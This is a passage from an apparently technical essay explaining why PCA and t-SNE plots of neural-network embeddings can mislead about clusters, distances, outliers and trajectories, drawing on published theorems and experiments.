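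The results can change even without a deliberately added distraction. Farquhar and colleagues took a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and added an instruction to interpret each question literally. Chinchilla's embeddings then separated more clearly by truth in the PCA plot, and sorting by the first component became more accurate, although the correct answers were the same. The effect was less consistent in the other models they tested.

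To remedy this, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes averaging the two embeddings in each pair, clustering the pairs by their most prominent features, and standardising each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, the word no longer varies within it and can't dominate the result. This works only if the clustering algorithm divides the pairs by the distracting feature. If it instead separated positive reviews from negative ones, standardising each cluster would remove the information the researcher wanted.

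Later research suggests that the problem isn't limited to PCA or probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to label data without human answers. The paper includes a test that the method was expected to fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, along with methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will answer hard ones correctly. None performed reliably well on datasets with features more prominent than truthfulness, and combining methods helped only partly.

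### Waves and arches that PCA creates

PCA can also make data look more structured than they are. For example, a path of three points might go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turn at a right angle to (1, 1). The first principal component runs in the direction from the first point to the last, and the middle point lies to one side. The plot shows a small arch, although the only rule was that each step go in a new direction.

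Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens over many steps. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. When there are far more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, as in the three-point example. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the position on component $k$ at step $t$, and that component's share of the variance, are approximately

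$$y_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Each component is a smooth wave. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give loops and figures called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

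The walk takes a new direction at every step, so the data are not essentially two-dimensional. Yet the first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, so a two-dimensional plot captures 76%, well above the 49.1% that de Bodt and colleagues reported for their mouse brain cells. A high percentage on the axes is therefore weak evidence of simple structure when the points form a sequence.

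Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted the weights of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, over the course of training. In the middle of training, the path of the weights looked much like a random walk. The main difference was that the first component accounted for more variance than the random-walk formula predicts, which suggests that the weights also drifted in a consistent direction. This comparison separated the drift from the curves that a random walk would also produce.

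The mathematics applies whatever the vectors represent, including embeddings of inputs, which the experiments did not cover. PCA works from distances, and in a random walk the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Embeddings of successive video frames would produce the same arch if their distances followed that pattern.

Smooth data can produce a similar effect without a random walk. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that change smoothly over time or space, and from copies of a brief signal shifted in time. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that such smoothness is nearly universal, so very different datasets can have similar components.

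A single oval cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. PCA computes its components from the covariance matrix alone, which is the same for all three sets. A scatter plot would reveal the dinosaur because those data have only two dimensions. When the data have hundreds of dimensions, the plot shows only a small part of them, and a shape that depends on the other dimensions may not be visible.

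An arch in a PCA plot can still reflect something real, such as an order in which neighbouring inputs have similar embeddings. Interpreting the bend in the middle as a turning point requires separate evidence, because a random walk produces a bend in the same place.

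## Are the groups in a t-SNE plot clusters?

t-SNE returns two coordinates for each embedding. It does not assign points to clusters, count clusters or test whether any exist. The groups that viewers see often match clusters in the embeddings, and mathematicians have proved that they will when the clusters are distinct enough. But t-SNE can also draw widely separated groups from embeddings that are all nearly the same distance apart, break continuous data into pieces, and hide clusters that exist.

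### Groups, clusters and classes

| | What decides which points belong together | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A viewer's judgement of the plot | Another viewer, or another run of t-SNE |
| Cluster | A stated rule, such as an algorithm and its settings | Another rule, or other vectors as its input |
| Class | A label from outside the network | Another labelling scheme |

Two viewers can reasonably divide the same plot in different ways. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, give an example in which a viewer who knows there are three clusters still has two equally valid ways to outline them. They propose formally defining a cluster as visible if, apart from a few stray dots, any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as either is from any dot outside. This definition doesn't always give a single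 set of clusters, but it does if every cluster in the data has fewer than twice as many points as any other.

Running a clustering algorithm on a t-SNE plot sets boundaries between groups of dots, but it doesn't show that the embeddings form the same groups. k-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to its cluster's mean, and DBSCAN joins points in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unassigned. Both use only the coordinates they are given, so on a plot they find clusters of dots, as HDBSCAN did for the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned earlier. If t-SNE has split a continuous set of embeddings in two, k-means will find the two halves, and a quality score computed on the plot will support the split.

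Clusters computed before plotting can be quite different from the groups in the plot. *DRtool* (2025) runs k-means on high-dimensional data for 1,500 handwritten digits to divide them into ten clusters, then colours a UMAP plot by cluster. Two of the clusters share one group, another is split between two groups, and a fourth is mixed with points from other clusters. This mismatch doesn't show whether the clusters or the groups are wrong, because k-means tends to produce compact, round clusters and may cut a long, curved one in half.

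Classes need not match clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) discusses a dataset with six classes that may form only three clusters, because three of the classes are mixed together in the plot and two others are mixed with each other. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes the opposite case, in which a single class, "abnormal", forms two dense regions in a t-SNE plot. A PCA projection splits the same class into one large region and two small ones. The PCA result is better evidence that the class has separate parts, because a PCA projection never increases the distance between points, so any gap in the plot is at least as wide in the data. t-SNE can create gaps that the data doesn't have.

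### When t-SNE provably shows the clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, in which a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the attraction between neighbours. They assumed that any two points in the same cluster have a similarity of at least

$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,n\,m},$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the dataset and $m$ the number in the cluster. With suitable settings, the dots of each cluster then contract exponentially fast into a small ball. The ball is smaller when the cluster's points have less similarity to points in other clusters.

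The proof doesn't rule out overlapping balls, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider it extremely unlikely that two clusters would contract to the same centre from a random start. They recommend an $\alpha$ of about $n/10$ with a step size of about 1. The usual settings, 12 and 200, multiply to 2,400, so the theorem covers datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points.

Arora and colleagues proved that the clusters also stay apart if distances within each cluster are nearly equal and squared distances between clusters are larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$. Early exaggeration then very probably makes every cluster visible in the sense defined above. For round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, clouds with a radius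 of 100 need centres only 10 apart, and projecting such clouds onto two random directions would merge them.

Real data rarely meet these conditions. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked them on several datasets. Linderman and Steinerberger's assumption failed for 92% of the within-cluster pairs of points in a synthetic dataset of two curved clusters, and for 23% and 48% in two image collections often used to test t-SNE. None of the datasets met the separation condition of Arora and colleagues. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that t-SNE plots of such data show the clusters, though the plots still may, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

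The theorems also describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and t-SNE continues for hundreds of steps after that. In the experiments in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, the final layout differed significantly from the one at the end of this phase. The same paper proves that if more than three points are all the same distance from one another, the two-dimensional layout with the lowest t-SNE loss puts every dot in the same place, which makes the plot useless. The paper raises the possibility that t-SNE produces good plots because it stops at a good local minimum before reaching the lowest possible loss.

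All of these guarantees apply only when the data is already known to be clustered, and they show that the plot will then have groups. Someone reading a plot needs to infer the reverse, that groups in the plot mean there are clusters in the data.

### Why the plot does not show how strong the clusters are

Bergam and colleagues studied the reverse question in the final version of their paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They measured the strength of a clustering mainly with the silhouette score. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

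$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. A score near 1 means that clusters are small compared with the distances between them. A score near 0 means that they are barely separated, and a negative score means that they overlap.

The main results follow from a short calculation. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between embeddings $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. The neighbour probability becomes

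$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

The constant contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Every width $\sigma_i$ therefore gives the same probabilities as before, so the search for the chosen perplexity finds the same widths. The rest of t-SNE uses only these probabilities, so every layout has the same loss as before. John Lee and Michel Verleysen described this property in 2011.

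We can always add a positive constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of embeddings by giving each embedding an extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that embedding and 0 for all the others. Any two embeddings then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

Suppose a set of embeddings forms two groups, with distances of 1 within each group and 2 between them, and $C = 100$.

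| | Within a group | Between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Original squared distance | 1 | 4 | |
| Squared distance plus 100 | 101 | 104 | |
| New distance | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |

Before the change, points in different groups were twice as far apart as points in the same group. After it, they are 1.5% farther apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE still produces exactly the same plot from the same starting layout.

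PCA would also keep the two groups apart, but the percentage of variance explained by its first component would show the change. If each group has 50 embeddings, adding the constant lowers that percentage from 61% to 2.5%. t-SNE axes have no equivalent percentage.

Bergam and colleagues proved general versions of this property for the layouts at which t-SNE can stop, which are those where the gradient is zero. For any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction, however small, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score and which has exactly the same possible plots at every perplexity. They also constructed a series of datasets, each made of two equal halves, with silhouette scores from 1 down to almost 0. All of them can produce the same plot, in which the two halves are perfectly separated.

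Another theorem shows that almost identical datasets can produce very different t-SNE plots. For any two plots that t-SNE could produce from datasets of $n$ points, however different they look, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by any smaller margin. To illustrate this, the researchers started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances very slightly in several ways. The resulting plots looked completely different from one another.

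They also built an impostor for a well-known set of measurements on 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much less separated. In a simpler example from an earlier version of the paper, 100 points in 100 dimensions have a silhouette score of 0.006, but their t-SNE plot shows two clear groups with a score of 0.918.

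An exact impostor needs almost as many dimensions as it has points, so 10,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each cannot form one. But noise can have nearly the same effect. If each coordinate contains independent noise of the same size, the noise adds a similar amount to every squared distance, and these amounts vary less relative to their size as the number of dimensions grows. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly equal as the number of dimensions rose, but the plots hardly changed. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE breaks the exact cancellation, but they still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

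The settings also affect how compact the groups look. When *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) plotted a million digits, it multiplied the attraction by 12 during the last 250 of 1,000 steps, and the groups contracted and became easier to tell apart.

### Are weakly separated groups false?

A defender of t-SNE could argue that the groups in an impostor are real. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The best k-means division into $k$ clusters also stays the same, because the constant adds $C(n-k)/2$ to the sum that k-means minimises, whichever division is chosen. In the single-cell example, hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, gave corresponding structures for the real data and the impostor.

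Two groups can also have a low silhouette score even though they are easy to tell apart. For example, two round Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 10 units apart. Two points from the same cloud are then typically 63.2 units apart, and two from different clouds 64.0, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.012. Yet the centres are ten standard deviations apart along the line joining them, so a linear classifier could separate the clouds almost perfectly. The score is low because 1,999 other directions contribute to every distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE has an advantage here, since its insensitivity to added constants may help filter out high-dimensional noise.

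The theorems show that a wide gap in a t-SNE plot can appear whether the distances between embeddings differ greatly or only slightly. They do not show that the groups in these plots are usually imaginary. An earlier version of the paper called the impostors "arbitrarily unclustered". The final version more cautiously states that a reader cannot infer the strength of the clustering from the plot, and that in some cases even the existence of clusters is uncertain.

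t-SNE can also create groups that correspond to no clusters at all, without anyone designing the data to mislead it. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran it on 2,000 points spread evenly along a straight line. Whether they started from a random layout or from PCA, the line broke into many pieces, and the breaks fell in different places. The random start ended with a slightly lower loss, although the PCA start had preserved the line better. Haridas and Murray also ran t-SNE nine times on a square grid of 400 evenly spaced points, using different random starts. In two of the runs, the grid twisted and split into two well-separated halves, and there were smaller splits in all nine.

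Linderman and Steinerberger attribute such breaks to t-SNE's random starting positions. The line is tangled when it first contracts, and t-SNE can't untangle it later. With their recommended settings, early exaggeration recovered the line in the right order. Haridas and Murray used low perplexities (5 for the line and 4 for the grid), so the number of breaks may not be typical. But any gap in these plots is false, since neighbouring points in the data are evenly spaced.

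### One added point can hide two clusters

t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two groups. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two groups disappeared. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

The added point has this effect because, in a single Gaussian cloud with many dimensions, a point at the mean is closer to almost every other point than they are to one another. With a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two random points are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the mean. t-SNE therefore makes the added point the main neighbour of all the others and pulls both groups towards it. PCA draws the original 400 points exactly as before, because a point at the mean changes neither the mean nor the directions of greatest variance.

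The researchers proved an extreme version of this result for a perplexity of 1. They constructed one dataset with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42, and showed that adding a single point to each makes the two indistinguishable under t-SNE.

Nobody is likely to add such a point by accident, so the experiment mostly shows how fragile the plot can be. On real data, the researchers needed more points. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to embed 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, and added 220 points, each an average of some randomly chosen articles and the centre of a larger cluster. This halved the silhouette score of the topics in the plot. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could still change the shape of UMAP's groups considerably.

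### Outliers that join a group

A point that appears inside a group may also be very far from the rest of that group in the data. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap that separates it from all the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). They prove that, for large datasets, this number cannot exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the data. In practice, the value in the plot was rarely above 0.2.

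t-SNE gives every point, however distant, a total similarity to the other points of at least $1/(2n)$. The plot can match this total only if an outlier's dot lies reasonably close to some of the others, so an outlier in the data may not look isolated in the plot.

In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together. When the researchers added 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, the five topics remained as distinct in the plot as before. A viewer could not have told from the plot that a third of the dots represented points far from every article.

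### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Yang and colleagues tested t-SNE on five datasets that they considered easy to cluster, with between 58,000 and 11 million points. They ran it for ten times the default number of steps, but none of the plots showed the main clusters. Three looked like a diamond filled with too many small groups, another was close to a single ball, and they called the last a "hairball".

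Changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 didn't improve the plots of the three smallest datasets, and neither did changing how quickly similarity falls with distance in the plot. Other optimisation procedures usually reached a lower loss, but their plots were no better. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, showed the clusters clearly even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. Yang and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in t-SNE's loss function rather than in the optimisation.

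As evidence that the clusters exist, they sorted the table of similarities by cluster and found that high similarities were concentrated within clusters. This evidence is limited, because a line of evenly spaced points cut in half would also pass the test. Only the few points near the cut would have neighbours on the other side. The experiments do show that t-SNE can fail to display a division that another method displays clearly. Whether each of those divisions counts as a cluster depends on the definition.

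### Clustering the embeddings themselves

It is safer to choose a clustering rule, apply it to the embeddings, and colour the plot by the resulting clusters. De Bodt and colleagues advise analysts to decide at the start whether they want a two- or three-dimensional picture to look at or a higher-dimensional representation for further analysis such as clustering. In practice, according to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), people usually make the plot first and then colour it by known labels or by the output of a clustering method.

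The choice of vectors to cluster matters more than the order of the steps. In the earlier version of the paper by Bergam and colleagues, the colours on the single-cell plots came from running DBSCAN on the t-SNE plot of the real data. In the final version, they came from hierarchical clustering of the real data itself, so the silhouette scores refer to clusters found without t-SNE.

Clustering embeddings directly can be unreliable because many algorithms work poorly in high dimensions, where distances become nearly equal and points are sparse. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) describes direct clustering as unlikely to give strong results for this reason, and discusses methods for reducing the dimension first. *Sifting the debris* (2024) encountered this problem with images of supernova remnants, the expanding clouds left by exploded stars. A network had turned each image into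 64 numbers, and there were fewer than three images per dimension. DBSCAN assigned only a small fraction of the objects to clusters, and the patterns those objects shared were barely clear. The study then ran DBSCAN on UMAP projections of various dimensions instead.

Clustering the t-SNE coordinates may recover real clusters hidden by noise, but it may also produce clusters from data that have none, and you can't tell from the result which has happened. The failure to find clusters in the original 64 dimensions was informative, since the study describes the objects as spread almost uniformly through them. Reducing the embeddings to a few dozen dimensions with PCA before clustering is a reasonable compromise, because PCA can't create gaps, although it may discard a direction that separates two clusters.

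*A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (2025) argues for clustering the plot itself, because people already interpret the groups they see there. A density-based algorithm is much faster and outlines regions much as a person would. This makes sense for labeling the visible regions in an interactive map of a large collection, but it doesn't help establish that those regions exist in the embeddings.

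K-means always returns clusters, and any other clustering algorithm will if its settings force it to. To test whether the clusters are stable, an analyst can repeat the clustering on random subsets of the inputs and with different starting points, then count how often pairs of inputs that were together stay together. The analyst can also compare the silhouette score with scores from artificial data, for example by drawing the same number of points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance matrix as the embeddings and clustering them in the same way. If the real embeddings score no higher, their silhouette score is not evidence of separate clusters.

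When two methods find the same groups, their agreement is weaker evidence of clusters if the methods work alike. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase, with their settings, behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the points' similarities. They therefore warn against treating t-SNE and spectral clustering as independent checks on each other.

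Even a stable cluster doesn't show which input feature its members share. For the four animal photographs, k-means with two clusters separates photographs 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, with a silhouette score of 0.68. The clusters and the score are the same for encoders A and B, although A responds to stripes and B to the watermark.

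## Which other readings of a t-SNE plot are safe?

Apart from groups, t-SNE's loss function gives real support to only one common reading of the plot, that adjacent dots are similar inputs, and even that holds only roughly. It gives no real support to reading a wide gap as a big difference, a compact group as a uniform one, a string of dots as a gradual process, or a change from one layer's plot to the next as a change in what the network represents.

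Every reading of a t-SNE plot depends on the settings. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows two plain clusters shrinking to lines or near-points when t-SNE stops after 10 to 120 steps, while 5,000 steps gave a stable layout. Pinched shapes in a published plot therefore suggest that t-SNE stopped too early. In most of the paper's small examples, repeated runs gave the same overall shape, but changing the perplexity made a large difference in nearly all of them.

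### Near neighbours

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, measured how well plots of three gene-activity datasets preserve neighbours. Each dot in these plots is a cell, and they compared each cell's ten nearest dots with its ten nearest cells in the full data. t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved more than 15% but less than 40% of the neighbours, so on average more than six of the ten nearest dots were not among the ten nearest cells. PCA plots preserved less than 5%.

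The wrong neighbours were usually similar to the right ones. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's nearest dots predicted its type with over 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for PCA. So it is fairly safe to conclude that adjacent dots come from the same region of the data, but not that the nearest dot is the most similar input. Anyone who wants the most similar input can compute the distances between embeddings directly.

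Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose we want two dots on the page to be closer than some distance $r$ exactly when their embeddings are neighbours. Then an embedding can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. With six, at least two of their dots would form an angle of 60 degrees or less with the central dot, and because both are closer than $r$ to the centre, they would also be closer than $r$ to each other. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more such neighbours.

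Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a general version. They describe a dataset by its pattern of links, with a link between each pair of neighbours, and require

$$\text{linked pairs: distance} < r, \qquad \text{unlinked pairs: distance} \ge \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link from the plot. For nearly all patterns of links among $n$ points, this takes at least about $n/15$ Euclidean dimensions, or 66 for a thousand points. Smaller values of $\alpha$ let linked and unlinked pairs overlap, but the number of dimensions needed still grows with $\log n$. Pronounced clusters do not generally remove the problem. The proofs that t-SNE displays well-separated clusters do not contradict this, because a plot can keep each cluster together while scrambling the neighbours inside it.

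"Nearly all patterns" counts every possible pattern equally, and most of those look random, with about half of all pairs linked. Real embeddings have more orderly neighbourhoods. Snoeck and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker bound for random patterns in which every point has the same small number of links, which is closer to practice. The theorem doesn't give the loss in any particular plot. Measuring that requires counting neighbours, as Lause and colleagues did.

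### Distances between groups

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson plotted three Gaussian clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the plot gave a good sense of the distances. At lower perplexities, the three clusters looked equally far apart. At 100, the arrangement was right, but one cluster looked much too small. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

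The definition of perplexity explains why 50 worked for the small clusters. A point in a cluster of 50 has only 49 other points in its cluster, so t-SNE can reach a perplexity of 50 only by assigning some similarity to points in other clusters, and it assigns more to the nearer cluster. In a cluster of 200, t-SNE can reach a perplexity of 100 within the same cluster, so the similarities contain almost no information about how far away the other clusters are. Real datasets usually have clusters of several sizes, so there may be no single perplexity that works for all of them.

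When the similarities constrain the groups' positions so weakly, the starting layout strongly influences where the groups end up. With a random start, the seed can determine which groups are next to each other. Starting from the PCA plot helps preserve the large-scale arrangement, but that arrangement then depends on what the first two components show.

Chari and Pachter (2023) tested this reading on real data in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by average distance, once in the full data and once in the plot. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.4 or lower, and some were negative. De Bodt and colleagues found the same trade-off on four datasets, where t-SNE kept the most near neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce the distances themselves, preserved overall distances best. To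 find out whether a network places dogs closer to cats than to trucks, it is better to measure the distances between the embeddings than to judge them from the plot.

### Size and density

You can learn almost nothing about how spread out a group's embeddings are from its size on the page. t-SNE adjusts the widths $\sigma_i$ to the scale of the distances, so if a group is very far from all the others, making every distance inside it ten times larger would not change how it is drawn. In the demonstration by Wattenberg and colleagues, two clusters appeared about the same size although one was ten times as dispersed. So a compact group of "ship" dots is not evidence that the network embeds ships closer together than dogs.

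In another of their demonstrations, two clusters of 75 points in 50 dimensions had the same centre, but one was 50 times tighter. At a perplexity of 30, the plot correctly showed the tight cluster inside the loose one but made the tight one far too large. At a perplexity of 50, the loose cluster's points formed a ring, which a viewer could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

Density comparisons are just as unreliable. Chari and Pachter drew density contours for mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. Some cell populations seemed to exist in only one condition when the plotting method used 5 neighbours, but that difference could disappear with 50. Some methods, such as densMAP, are designed to preserve density, but standard t-SNE is not.

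### Continuous paths

A gradual change in the data may appear as a straight path, a bent one or several separate pieces. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two runs showed an unbroken circle and three broke it in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed apart from rotation or reflection. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. When they plotted two straight parallel lines of points, both lines bent slightly outwards even at suitable perplexities.

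t-SNE can miss a real progression too. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, small lumps of tissue grown in a laboratory, sampled over 120 days. t-SNE emphasised separate groups and did not show the continuous development. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method based on the eigenvectors of a neighbour graph, recovered it as its first component.

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, gives an example with social consequences. UMAP split the genotypes of Puerto Rican and African American people into two distinct groups, with some people from each population in the other's group. PCA placed the same people at varying positions between European and West African populations, with no clear division, which fits what is known about their mixed ancestry. A reader of the UMAP plot could have mistaken differences of degree in ancestry for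 a division between two separate kinds of people.

A t-SNE plot can also show paths that don't exist in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists such non-existent trajectories as a known artefact. A path in a plot of embeddings is therefore a reason to test whether some property changes steadily along it in the full vectors, and a gap is not evidence that nothing lies between the points on either side.

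### Why dots jump across gaps

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain many of these breaks by asking where t-SNE would put one extra point. They hold all existing dots still and define

$$g(z) = \arg\min_{y}\, L(y; z),$$

where $z$ is the new embedding and $L$ contains the parts of the loss that depend on its dot $y$. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, so $g$ serves as an approximate one.

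The approximation assumes that a single point hardly affects the others. When Liu and colleagues deleted one point from datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, the layout changed by about 3% to 7% on average. The assumption can fail for specially chosen points. For example, Bergam and colleagues hid two clusters by placing one point at the mean.

Liu and colleagues then moved a point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Its lowest-loss position in the plot stayed in one group until just before halfway, then jumped across the gap to the other when the point moved another 1% of the distance. Near the middle, the loss has a local minimum in each group, and a tiny move can change which is lower. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because inputs that lie between two clusters look like clear members of one.

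A fracture-inducing discontinuity is more local and breaks the plot into small groups in arbitrary places. It happens at low perplexity, where the loss has many small dips in which points get stuck. Raising the perplexity usually smooths these dips out.

Each problem has its own diagnostic. The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its embedding shifts a moderate distance, so high scores mark points near an overconfident jump. When t-SNE tore a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) in two, high scores appeared exactly along the tear. The singularity score measures how sensitive a dot's position is to a tiny shift. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, so it is large where the loss is nearly flat in some direction.

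Singularity scores can guide the choice of perplexity. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the point where they level off. For 421 mouse stem cells, this method gave a perplexity of 25. A competing diagnostic gave 3, which produced more spurious groups and preserved neighbourhoods less well (0.50 against 0.56 on a correlation measure).

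They also tested the perturbation score on a ResNet-18, a neural network trained to classify the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and added photographs of textures that belonged to none of them. In the t-SNE plot, some texture images landed inside the compact groups for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the embeddings themselves, these images lay between the other textures and the CIFAR-10 images and resembled both. A viewer without labels would have taken them for ordinary members of the groups.

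For those three groups, the perturbation score separated texture images from genuine members with an average AUC of 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5, so the score is useful but far from reliable. Computing an exact score took about 35 seconds per point on a laptop, and shortcuts reduced this to half a second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss distortions with other causes, such as the starting layout.

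### Comparing the plots of two layers or models

Suppose dogs and cats overlap in the plot of one layer and separate in the plot of a later one. The embeddings may have changed, the random start may have led to a different layout, or the later layer may have crossed a threshold at which a small difference in distances produces a wide gap in the plot. Two layers can also separate the same classes to very different degrees and still produce similar plots, because t-SNE ignores a constant added to all squared distances.

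Chari and Pachter found a case where comparing two plots gives the wrong answer. They combined two pancreas datasets twice, each time with a different correction method that is supposed to mix cells from different experiments. In the UMAP plots, one method seemed to mix the cells well and the other seemed to leave them apart, but in the full data both methods mixed them to a similar extent.

A safer way to compare two layers is to compute the same quantity from each layer's vectors, such as the share of each input's nearest neighbours that have its label. Running t-SNE with several seeds on each layer also helps, because a difference between layers means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs on one layer. Irizarry reports that UMAP plots of random points changed at every rerun, but each rerun used new points as well as a new random start. Another useful check is to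 project the embeddings onto a single direction, as Hoyt and Owen did with their bags.

### How often researchers misread the plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used dimension reduction in visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They sorted the papers' readings of plots into seven kinds and used earlier evaluations to decide which methods suit each kind.

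| Reading | Better suited methods |
|---|---|
| Which points are neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Which points are outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Which points form clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| How far apart two points are | PCA, MDS |
| How well labelled classes separate | PCA, MDS |
| How far apart clusters are | PCA, MDS |
| How dense clusters are | PCA, MDS |

Most papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters used a suitable method. Far fewer did for the other four readings, because researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for those as well. t-SNE had the most mismatches and UMAP the highest proportion, though around half the uses of PCA and MDS were also mismatches. The pattern remained when the reviewers left out papers that predated the best-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP.

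These figures count unsuitable choices, and a paper may still reach a correct conclusion from an unsuitable plot. The reviewers judged each method as a whole because hardly any paper reported its settings. They approved of t-SNE for finding outliers, but it can draw extreme outliers inside a group.

According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE can show how much labelled classes mix but exaggerates the distance between them. This finding matters most for neural networks, because analysts often use class separation to explain how a classifier distinguishes its inputs.

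About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. t-SNE's optimisation is non-convex, so different starting points can produce different layouts, but one paper justified using t-SNE by claiming that non-convexity makes it stable.

Interviews with 12 people who use the methods suggest why this continues. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists. Five of them partly blamed the well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer plots with clearly separated groups.

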